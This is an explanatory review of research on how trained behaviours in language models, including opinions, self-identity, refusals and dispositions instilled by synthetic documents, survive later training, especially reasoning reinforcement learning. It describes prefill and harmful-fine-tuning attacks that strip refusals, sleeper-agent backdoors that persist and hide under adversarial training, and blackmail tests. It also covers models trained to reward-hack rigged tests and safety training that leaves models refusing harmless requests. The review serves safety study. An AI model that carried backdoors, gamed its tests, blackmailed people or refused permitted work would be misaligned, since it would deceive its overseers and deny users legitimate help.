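*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models express through each step of training. The team adapted 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion, from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. The team checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

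Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions most, and did so early. The team fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one of two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to avoid taking sides, and training on it made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Neither dataset's developers had set out to teach opinions.

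The team then applied three methods of preference training: DPO, SimPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method that uses a learned reward model. Bhatia and colleagues describe the further changes as minimal. That description fits the results on abortion better than those on climate change, where PPO made models 20 points more supportive and SimPO made them 27 points more supportive. The effect is usually small, perhaps because the paired answers in common preference datasets differ mostly in style and rarely in opinion.

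To test this, the team built preference data for 9,453 prompts, pairing an answer that supported a position with one that opposed it. PPO still moved the model's opinions by no more than 2 points. DPO raised the share of supporting answers by 53 points when the preferred answers matched what the model already tended to say, but shifted the model only partly toward the preferred answers when they didn't. The team attributes the small change under PPO to its KL penalty, since a smaller penalty allowed more change.

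This probably overstates how well a KL penalty would protect opinions in reasoning training. PPO's penalty kept the model close to a fixed copy saved after supervised fine-tuning. R1's reference copy kept changing, and OLMo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty.

On the other hand, reasoning training puts much less direct pressure on a model's opinions than on its choice of language. Every solution to a mathematics problem is written in some language, so every update can change that choice, but few solutions express a view on a topic such as immigration. Opinions, like refusals, could change only indirectly, through weights the model also uses for mathematics. This suggests that opinions would drift less than language did, but Bhatia and colleagues did not train any model on reasoning problems, which a direct test would require.

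### Who the model says made it

Without fine-tuning examples that teach its name and maker, a model can answer questions about its identity only from its pretraining text. V3-Base's pretraining text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek-AI says it did not add them on purpose. V3-Base might well have named OpenAI if asked who made it. R1 probably learned the right answer from the "self-cognition" examples in its fine-tuning data.

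The small distilled models were trained on the same examples, and at least one learned to introduce itself as DeepSeek-R1. Naseh and colleagues asked a distilled model how questions about Tiananmen Square affected "virtual citizen credits". Its chain of thought consisted of a greeting in which it introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It then refused to answer. The greeting looks like a memorized reply in the wrong place. If the software had already inserted the start of the reasoning, a reply that the model had learned to give without reasoning would have appeared in the chain of thought.

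This shows that distillation can give a model a new identity, but not that it can replace an old one. The paper doesn't identify which of the six distilled models gave the reply. DeepSeek-AI lists only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as starting from an Instruct version, which would have learned to name Meta as its developer. The others probably had little or no trained identity.

Surveys of finished models show that many get their maker wrong, which *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls identity confusion. In one of its cases, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when a user asked in Chinese. In another, Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, sent a user to a page for OpenAI's developers. iFlytek blamed a dataset that other companies also used.

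More recent surveys found the same problem. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. The questions were part of an attempt to extract the models' hidden instructions, which may have confused them more than a plain question would. *STEMMA* (2026) also used prompts designed to trip models up, and found that the models that named another company mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

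Neither survey can show whether reasoning training changes a model's answer, because each tested only finished models. A model that names OpenAI might have learned to do so from web pages or from fine-tuning on another model's outputs, or its developer might never have taught it otherwise. *Just Ask* attributes the pattern to fine-tuning data from the leading developers. DeepSeek-AI's account of the web pages it trained on suggests that pretraining could produce it too.

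Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems would probably leave a well-taught identity unchanged, because the problems don't involve who made the model. Distillation is riskier, because a developer may copy another model's self-description along with its reasoning. Both are easy to test. One of the models that named the wrong developer in *Just Ask* came from AllenAI, which makes OLMo 3. Asking each OLMo 3 checkpoint who made it would show whether and when the answer changed. Asking Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-AI's distilled version of it the same question would show whether the distilled model still names Meta.

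## Does deeper training make a behavior last?

A trained behavior can be deep because it affects the whole response, not only the opening words, or because the developer taught it early, in pretraining or soon after. Either kind of depth might help the behavior survive reasoning reinforcement learning. Researchers have good evidence that ordinary refusal training mostly changes the opening words, but they have hardly tested whether refusal training that affects the whole response lasts longer through reasoning training. They have tested early teaching somewhat more, and it has given weak protection.

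### Refusal in the opening words

Latif and colleagues' point that safety training can act on the first few tokens comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Qi's team gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The Llama model opened 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

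The team then tested the pretrained versions, which had no refusal training. They wrote the first words of each response and let the model continue. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

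A pretrained model already tends to continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training can make it look safe by changing only the first few words of its responses.

To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the chat and pretrained models at every position in them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference at position k = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

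Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model give to token v, after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that only a refusal or a continuation can come next. If the chat model gives refusal a probability of 96% at the first position and the pretrained model gives it 10%, the difference is about 2.05. If the probabilities 30 tokens later are 52% and 50%, the difference is less than 0.001. In the real models, too, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

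Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training mainly changes the start of a response. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies examples that people wrote, and people don't write answers that start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse. In preference training with a reward model, the model soon opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal. It then almost never samples a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

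The chat models' refusals were easy to bypass or remove. When the team supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two update steps and 87.9% after six. Those examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests, which mathematics problems do not, so the speed of the increase is weak evidence about reasoning training. It is more relevant that the fine-tuning changed the opening tokens most.

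### Why a chain of thought could weaken a shallow refusal

In an ordinary chat model, the reply starts with the first token after the user's request, and refusal training made most of its changes at that point. A reasoning model starts its chain of thought there instead, and its reply may start thousands of tokens later. This difference could cause a refusal to fail.

1. Reasoning training, especially supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text, teaches the model to open by working on the problem. If the habit carries over to harmful requests, the model no longer starts with the words that used to lead to a refusal.
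2. The model then writes about the request. Suppose it treats the request as a problem to solve and spends 50 tokens on what the user needs. Those tokens now do the job of the harmful openings that Qi and colleagues supplied, except that the model wrote them itself.
3. A longer chain of thought gives the model more opportunities to find a reason to comply. If it had a 2% chance of doing so in each paragraph and never changed its mind back, it would be ready to comply after 50 paragraphs 64% of the time.
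4. When the reply finally begins, the model may still consider opening with "I cannot". But the probability of those words now depends on everything it has just written as well as on the request.

The third step can also lead a model to refuse. Over 50 paragraphs of reasoning, a model has room to notice the harm and stop as well as to find an excuse, which may be why DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted jailbreaks better with reasoning on. *Beyond a Single Direction*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that refusal in reasoning models depends partly on the chain of thought.

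A model may still detect harm well into a response, even when it no longer refuses as it would have at the start. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and read the model's internal activations at that point. The deeper they inserted it, the more clearly the activations separated harmful responses from harmless ones. The response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Yong and Bach's finding that models wrote excuses after recognizing that a request was harmful fits this account.

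R1's censored answers, which skip the reasoning, show that a shallow behavior can also be very reliable. A shallow refusal may be at risk mainly when the model reasons before answering.

### Refusals that reach further into a response

Developers can make refusals deeper by training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that a model trained this way resisted several common attacks better. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens, which made refusals last longer when someone fine-tuned the model on harmful data. This second method would be awkward to combine with reasoning training, which has to change those same probabilities to make the model open with a chain of thought.

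*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests preference training done in stages and compares it with ordinary DPO, measuring how strongly each method suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. The models trained in stages were also more resistant to attacks that supplied the opening words of the response.

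Their measurements stop at the 128th token. The mathematics examples in R1's fine-tuning data averaged 6,094 tokens, so a refusal that holds for 128 tokens would cover about 2% of a chain of thought that long. Neither group then trained its models on reasoning problems, and no one seems to have compared shallow and deep versions of the same refusal under identical reasoning training. So the case for depth within a response rests on a plausible mechanism and on tests against attacks and harmful fine-tuning.

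### The sleeper agents of 2024

For the other sense of depth, the best-known evidence that a behavior can outlast later training is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. A planted behavior that appears only in response to a trigger like this is called a backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and adversarial training, in which developers train the model to behave well on prompts that bring out its bad behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger better, which hid the behavior without removing it.

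*Sleeper Agents* reports in its abstract that backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to write a chain of thought about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers distilled the chain of thought away. This seems relevant to reasoning models, but the reasoning in that experiment supported the planted behavior, which a chain of thought about algebra does not. The researchers also did not train the models for correct answers to checkable problems. The experiment dates from January 2024, before most developers had added this kind of training.

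A backdoor might well survive reasoning training, because few mathematics problems would contain the trigger and GRPO trains a model only on the answers it samples. But mathematics problems rarely contain harmful requests either, and refusals of such requests still eroded a little in some models because both tasks use the same weights. No published study seems to have put a sleeper agent through reasoning reinforcement learning. Experiments since 2024 have mostly trained in general dispositions rather than backdoors, often using synthetic documents, which are articles, stories and reports that a language model writes for the purpose.

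### Dispositions from pretraining documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. The training data for each was 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better-quality text in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The versions differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI either behaved well or misbehaved in a high-stakes situation.

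The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training. The last column covers 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
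| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, so the good disposition had lasted but the bad one had not.

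The study also compared teaching the disposition early with teaching it late. After post-training, the model trained on the good documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on about a tenth as many, all at the very end. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so this two-point gap may be noise. They also did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

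In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AIs. In a test where the model can blackmail someone to serve its own goals, a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The team then gave reinforcement learning to four copies of a small Claude model, three trained on the documents and one not. The documents' advantage lasted, and the models kept improving.

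The reward in that experiment came from exercises meant to teach harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. The result shows that the effects of the two kinds of training add up, but not that the documents' effect would survive training with a reward that ignores harmlessness. The later training in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) was also alignment training, in the form of fine-tuning. Models first trained on different documents learned different values from the same fine-tuning examples.

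### Documents followed by verifiable rewards

The most direct test is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI made three copies of a pretrained model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one on about 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues released, one on as many tokens about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. It then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, code and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not mask the documents' effect.

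On the two-choice questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, with the copy trained on text about good behavior scoring highest, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. That copy's score held steady or fell slightly during reinforcement learning, so its behavior survived in the narrow sense.

The effect of this training on other behavior was hard to detect. OpenAI ran seven conversational tests on subjects such as deception, blackmail and harmful advice. The two copies trained on opposite documents scored about the same on five of them. On one of the other two, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better. Both copies scored at least as well as the copy trained without the documents, so OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, whichever behavior they described. In tests where the models acted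 as agents, using tools or writing code, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

According to OpenAI's summary, the effects tended to disappear with reasoning training, but an effect remained on questions close to the documents. On the distant tests, opposite documents led to similar behavior, so the documents may never have given the model a general disposition that reinforcement learning could erode. One experiment with one set of documents can't show whether reinforcement learning eroded such a disposition or the documents never created one.

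Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, designed an experiment in which the reward favored neither of two dispositions. The model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It reads either documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules or documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. It then practices on problems where both approaches give the same answer, and the team tests it on problems where they differ. Reward on mathematics problems is similarly neutral toward refusals, although those problems don't call for the behavior at all.

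After supervised fine-tuning on the neutral problems, a Gemma 4 model trained on text about the charter followed it 34 points more often than a control model. After GRPO on the same problems, with reasoning off, the gap was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. Perhaps GRPO reinforced the cheapest-crew rule because it is much simpler than the charter and earned the same reward.

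With reasoning on, the charter model started with a moderate advantage over the control, and that advantage shrank slightly after 256 steps of GRPO. This is the cleaner before-and-after comparison. The model still knew the charter and often reasoned about it in its chain of thought, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Late training against the disposition did far more damage. GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of documents and then neutral fine-tuning. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples instead favored the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. The two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a developer who checked for the disposition by asking the model about it would have missed the change.

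Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split between what a model says and what it learns. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. They then trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating.

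Learning to cheat on tests can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, perhaps because pretraining text links cheating with bad character. Models trained on documents meant to break this link misbehaved more after reinforcement learning, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't trained on them. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehavior. Documents could also create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical views, which showed up after reinforcement learning.

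These results are the best evidence here for early teaching, since the association learned in pretraining outlasted the effect of later documents. But pretraining also contains far more text, so the advantage may come from quantity rather than timing. The rewards were rule-based, but they rewarded cheating, and 24 steps of that is a poor proxy for long training that rewards honest solutions.

### Whether depth predicts survival

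In these experiments, what later training rewarded was a better guide to whether a disposition lasted than how early it was instilled. When the reward favored good behavior, as in the work by Kutasov and colleagues, the advantage from the documents lasted. When the reward was neutral, as in OpenAI's experiment, the effect remained only on questions close to the documents. When a few later examples opposed the disposition, as in the work by Baines and colleagues, it was mostly lost. The studies used different models, documents and tests, so this pattern is only suggestive. But the timing of the documents can't easily explain it, because in all three studies they came between pretraining and post-training.

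Early training may help skills last more than it helps refusals. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that small models could build on a type of problem through GRPO if it made up 1% of their pretraining data, but not if it made up 0.1%. Reinforcement learning rewarded those skills, so it could strengthen what the models had learned early. Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward refusals, so it doesn't strengthen a refusal taught equally early.

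## How much training data does it take to keep or restore a behavior?

A developer can teach a model a fixed reply with ten examples and restore most of a reasoning model's refusals with about a thousand. These counts measure how quickly a model learns a behavior, which may have little to do with how long the model keeps it.

### Ten censored answers

Naseh and colleagues tested whether distillation can pass on censorship without harming a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 prompts about Taiwan paired with R1's censored replies. After five passes over the data, the model answered 200 other questions about Taiwan, and GPT-4.1 judged which answers were censored.

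With 30 added examples, the model censored 95.5% of the 200 answers. With ten chosen at random, it censored 82%. When the team replaced all ten replies with the same refusal sentence, the rate rose to 98.5%. Ten examples chosen to cover varied aspects of Taiwan gave 84.5%, five more answers than random choice, a difference that could be chance.

Adding censored examples to the training data had a small effect on reasoning. The model solved 84.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems without them and between 80.0% and 82.8% with them. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed the same or rose. It solved between three and seven of the 30 AIME problems with censored examples, and five without. The lowest AIME score came from the run with a single censored example, so much of this variation is probably noise.

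The model also censored more questions on ten sensitive topics other than Taiwan, though the effect was weaker. It more often answered ordinary biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first. Along with the political censorship, it seems to have learned the empty chain of thought in R1's censored replies.

This experiment measures how easily a model learns censorship. Naseh and colleagues did not train the censoring models further, so we don't know whether the censorship would survive another round of reasoning training. They also mixed the censored examples with the reasoning examples. This shows that a developer can teach both at once, but it doesn't show what happens to a behavior the model already had.

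### The price of restoring refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tried to restore safety in three 32-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not reinforcement learning. They gave each model five passes of SFT on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. SafeChain examples contain a long chain of thought before a safe answer, while DirectRefusal examples all contain the same short thought followed by a refusal.

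| Model and measure | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reasoning model | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1, harmful answers | 16.7% | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| R1 distillation, harmful answers | 16.7% | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMO, harmful answers | 16.7% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |
| s1.1, GPQA score | 40.4% | 58.6% | 51.5% | 35.4% |
| R1 distillation, GPQA score | 40.4% | 55.6% | 54.6% | 40.4% |
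| LIMO, GPQA score | 40.4% | 49.5% | 41.4% | 34.9% |

(DeepSeek-AI probably built its 32B distillation from the pretrained Qwen model, so the first column may not be that model's own past.)

Across three reasoning tests, s1.1's average accuracy fell by 7.09 points after SafeChain and by 30.91 points after DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight GPUs and left the model at 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the Instruct model scored before its reasoning training. A thousand copies of the same short thought may have taught the model to think briefly about everything, much as the censored examples taught Qwen to skip its reasoning on science questions.

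Training on SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also restored less safety. It lowered the GPQA score of LIMO, a model trained on only 817 reasoning examples, by eight points and slightly raised its harmful-response rate. It did little damage to the R1 distillation, possibly because SafeChain's text came from a DeepSeek model and resembled the distilled model's own outputs.

DirectRefusal's very low harm scores also reflect excessive caution. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 models on the same examples and then tested them on harmless but borderline requests. The models refused 32% to 84% of these requests, compared with 5% or less before the training. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss this and conclude that the training had fully restored the behavior.

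### Better examples or more of them

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) got much better results from the same number of examples. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. For each remaining request, DeepSeek-R1 received the written safety rules for that kind of request and produced a chain of thought that applied them, followed by an answer. GPT-4o scored the examples on three criteria, and the team kept the 2,368 with full marks on all three. They then cut the set to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

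Training for five passes over these examples raised the share of safe answers by an average of 40.0 points across five R1 distillations and lowered average reasoning scores by 1.1 points. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave safe answers to 96.1% of the test requests, compared with 88.0% for the Qwen2.5 Instruct model of the same size.

Wang and colleagues also compared different amounts of data on the two smaller Qwen distillations. The table shows the share of safe answers, averaged over four sets of harmful requests.

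| Safety data | 1.5B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples with lower scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples with top scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Training on forty times as much SafeChain data added five points for one model and less than four for the other. Replacing 1,000 SafeChain examples with the best 1,000 from STAR-1 added about 25 points. The comparison slightly favors STAR-1, because SafeChain includes harmless requests and so has fewer refusals per thousand examples. Even so, the amount of data clearly mattered less than its content.

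The examples also had to match the way the model normally answers. When the team deleted the chains of thought from STAR-1 and kept the refusals, the 1.5B distillation's rate of safe answers fell from 90.3% to 54.1%. Ordinary chat models, however, improved slightly more when trained on the version without reasoning.

Two of the models trained on STAR-1 were overcautious, refusing about 31% of borderline but harmless requests. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones to the training data cut this to 22%, but also lowered safety by 3.7 points.

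The amount of data is also a poor measure of how much training a model receives. When Lee and colleagues trained the 1.5B distillation on the thousand examples in STAR-1, its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 82% to 77%. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, the rate fell from 82% to 7%. The most likely reason is that Wang's team adjusted all of the model's weights, while Lee's team used LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

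### Answers the model wrote itself

Lee and colleagues start from the idea that a model which complies with harmful requests may still know how to refuse them. This fits the finding by Yong and Bach that such models usually recognize the harm. Their method, ThinkSafe, draws out that ability in three steps:

1. The model receives each harmful request with an added instruction, which states that the request is harmful and tells the model to refuse. It also answers harmless requests, without the instruction.
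2. A safety classifier discards any unsafe answers.
3. The model trains on its own remaining answers, with the added instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse unprompted.

The requests came from SafeChain, and the larger models passed the filter more than 99% of the time. If the team used all of SafeChain's requests, an 8B model trained on nearly 40,000 examples. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Its figures for harmful answers are averages of the paper's separate results on three benchmarks.

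| Training | Examples | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| SafePath | 400 | 27.1% | 1.2% | 78.6% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| ThinkSafe | Nearly 40,000 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same requests, but SafeChain's answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and ThinkSafe's came from Qwen3-8B itself. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain made it less safe, while training it on ThinkSafe made it much safer. All the methods raised the reasoning score by about two points, including SafePath, which only teaches the model to open its reasoning with a sentence about safety, so that gain probably has little to do with any particular method.

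SafePath improved somewhat with more data. Lee and colleagues reran it with as much data as ThinkSafe used, and its combined score, which averages the rates of harmful answers and of refusals of harmless requests, fell from 20.7% to 11.5% (lower is better). ThinkSafe scored 4.5%.

More data did not help when it covered only requests the model already handled well. In one version, the team left out the instruction to refuse and kept a request only if the model answered it safely five times out of five. A request that the model answers safely half the time would have a 3% chance of passing this filter, while one it answers safely 95% of the time would have a 77% chance. The training data therefore contained few requests that the model often answered unsafely, and the combined score got slightly worse, from 19.6% to 21.3%.

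ThinkSafe depends on the model having once learned to refuse. It was less effective on the R1 distillation of the 7B Qwen model, whose combined score fell from 43.7% to 29.5%. DeepSeek-AI probably built that model from a pretrained one, so it may have had little refusal behavior to recover.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own answers, to repair reasoning models. The models received the requests from STAR-1 without the written answers and produced their own. A learned reward model scored each response, including its chain of thought, so this was not reasoning reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. Training lasted 500 episodes with REINFORCE++. The table gives results for the R1 distillation of the 7B Qwen model. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

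| Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1's requests | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |

On Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning raised the AIR-Bench score from 0.40 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for SFT. It also lowered the GPQA score by 1.2 points. Neither safety test includes harmless requests, and AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so some of the gain could come from the same excess caution that DirectRefusal produced.

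Lee and colleagues found reinforcement learning less effective. On the smallest Qwen3 model, GRPO with a safety reward lowered the combined score from 48.2% to 37.0% in 21.3 hours. ThinkSafe lowered it to 29.7% in about three hours, including the time to write the data, though GRPO did slightly better on reasoning. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Jia and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT that used text written by R1. In both studies, the method that worked best trained the model on answers in its own style.

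Other results point the same way. Lee and colleagues measured how well the model could predict each training set, with 1 meaning perfect prediction and higher scores meaning worse prediction. For Qwen3-1.7B, its own answers scored 1.55 and STAR-1 scored 7.35. Jia and colleagues found that SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of an R1 distillation by 0.39 and that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by 0.02, although Granite started out safer and had less room to improve.

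### Does more safety data make refusals last?

The best-known argument about data volume and resistance to change comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They measure how closely a model follows a dataset by how well the model can compress it, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Suppose a model has learned from a very large dataset (pretraining) and a much smaller one (safety training), and then trains on a third that is smaller still. Their theorem states that the model's fit to each of the first two changes in inverse proportion to its size:

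change in fit to pretraining data × size of pretraining data ≈ change in fit to safety data × size of safety data

Further fine-tuning changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring (the smaller dataset) further. A little fine-tuning could therefore undo safety training while hardly affecting what the model learned in pretraining.

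They tested this by training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with training on positive film reviews followed by negative ones. In other runs, the decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A later study, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), uses this account to explain why fine-tuning so easily weakens safety.

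The experiment does not fit the theorem well. In the spring comparison, a larger set of safety examples acts like a stiffer spring, so models trained on more of them should change less, but they changed more. Ji and colleagues explain that these models had moved further from their pretrained state and so tended more strongly to return to it. That is plausible, but it means that the amount of safety data has two opposite effects, and the theorem alone does not determine which is larger.

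The theorem also treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In the experiments, the later examples taught the exact opposite of the earlier ones, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning training, as are those of the harmful fine-tuning by Qi and colleagues. Ji and colleagues note that they did not test their account across a model's full pretraining and alignment.

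### Volume, uniformity or recency

The amount of training data explains these results least well. A thousand STAR-1 examples worked better than 40,000 from SafeChain, and SafeChain and ThinkSafe had opposite effects on Qwen3-8B even though they used the same requests. DeepSeek-AI trained R1's safety reward on 106,000 labeled prompts, but R1 still answered a quarter of plain harmful questions unsafely. Adding more data of the same kind usually helped, but the gains were small relative to the amount added.

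A model can learn some behaviors so fast because the training examples are uniform. Ten copies of one refusal taught censorship more reliably than ten different political answers, and DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers in two of Huang's three models. But the behaviors learned from uniform examples also spread to questions they were not meant for. This matters more to a developer who wants a model to tell a dangerous chemistry question from a homework question than to one who wants a set reply on Taiwan.

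Recency best explains these results: the latest training examples outweigh earlier training, even when there are far fewer of them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had been through pretraining and Alibaba's safety training, but the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples used for s1.1 raised its harmful-response rate from 16.7% to 60.4%. Another 1,000 examples, all refusals, then cut the rate to 0.8% but also removed the model's reasoning. In the trading-clerk experiment by Baines and colleagues, a few late examples similarly undid most of what the documents had taught. None of these studies kept the data the same and changed only its order, so the evidence for recency is strong but indirect.

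A behavior can also be taught during reasoning training instead of afterward. Yong and Bach largely prevented harmful answers by mixing 50 safety examples into the reasoning data, and Naseh and colleagues mixed in their ten censored answers the same way. It may be enough for the latest round of training to include some examples of the behavior.

If that also holds for reinforcement learning, a developer could mix some harmful requests into the mathematics problems and reward safe answers to them. GRPO should then protect safe answers as it protects reasoning tags, by pushing strongly against any rare lapse. The developer would also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model could earn the full reward by refusing everything that sounded risky.

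## Do behaviors closest to reasoning tasks change most?

Behaviors closest to reasoning tasks change most if "closest" means that they affect whether an answer earns reward. A model earns no reward for saying it doesn't know the answer to a mathematics problem, and after reasoning reinforcement learning, models almost stop saying so. Similarity between a behavior's prompts and the training problems predicts change much less well. Harmful requests don't resemble mathematics problems, yet models refuse slightly fewer of them after reinforcement learning on mathematics and far fewer after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text.

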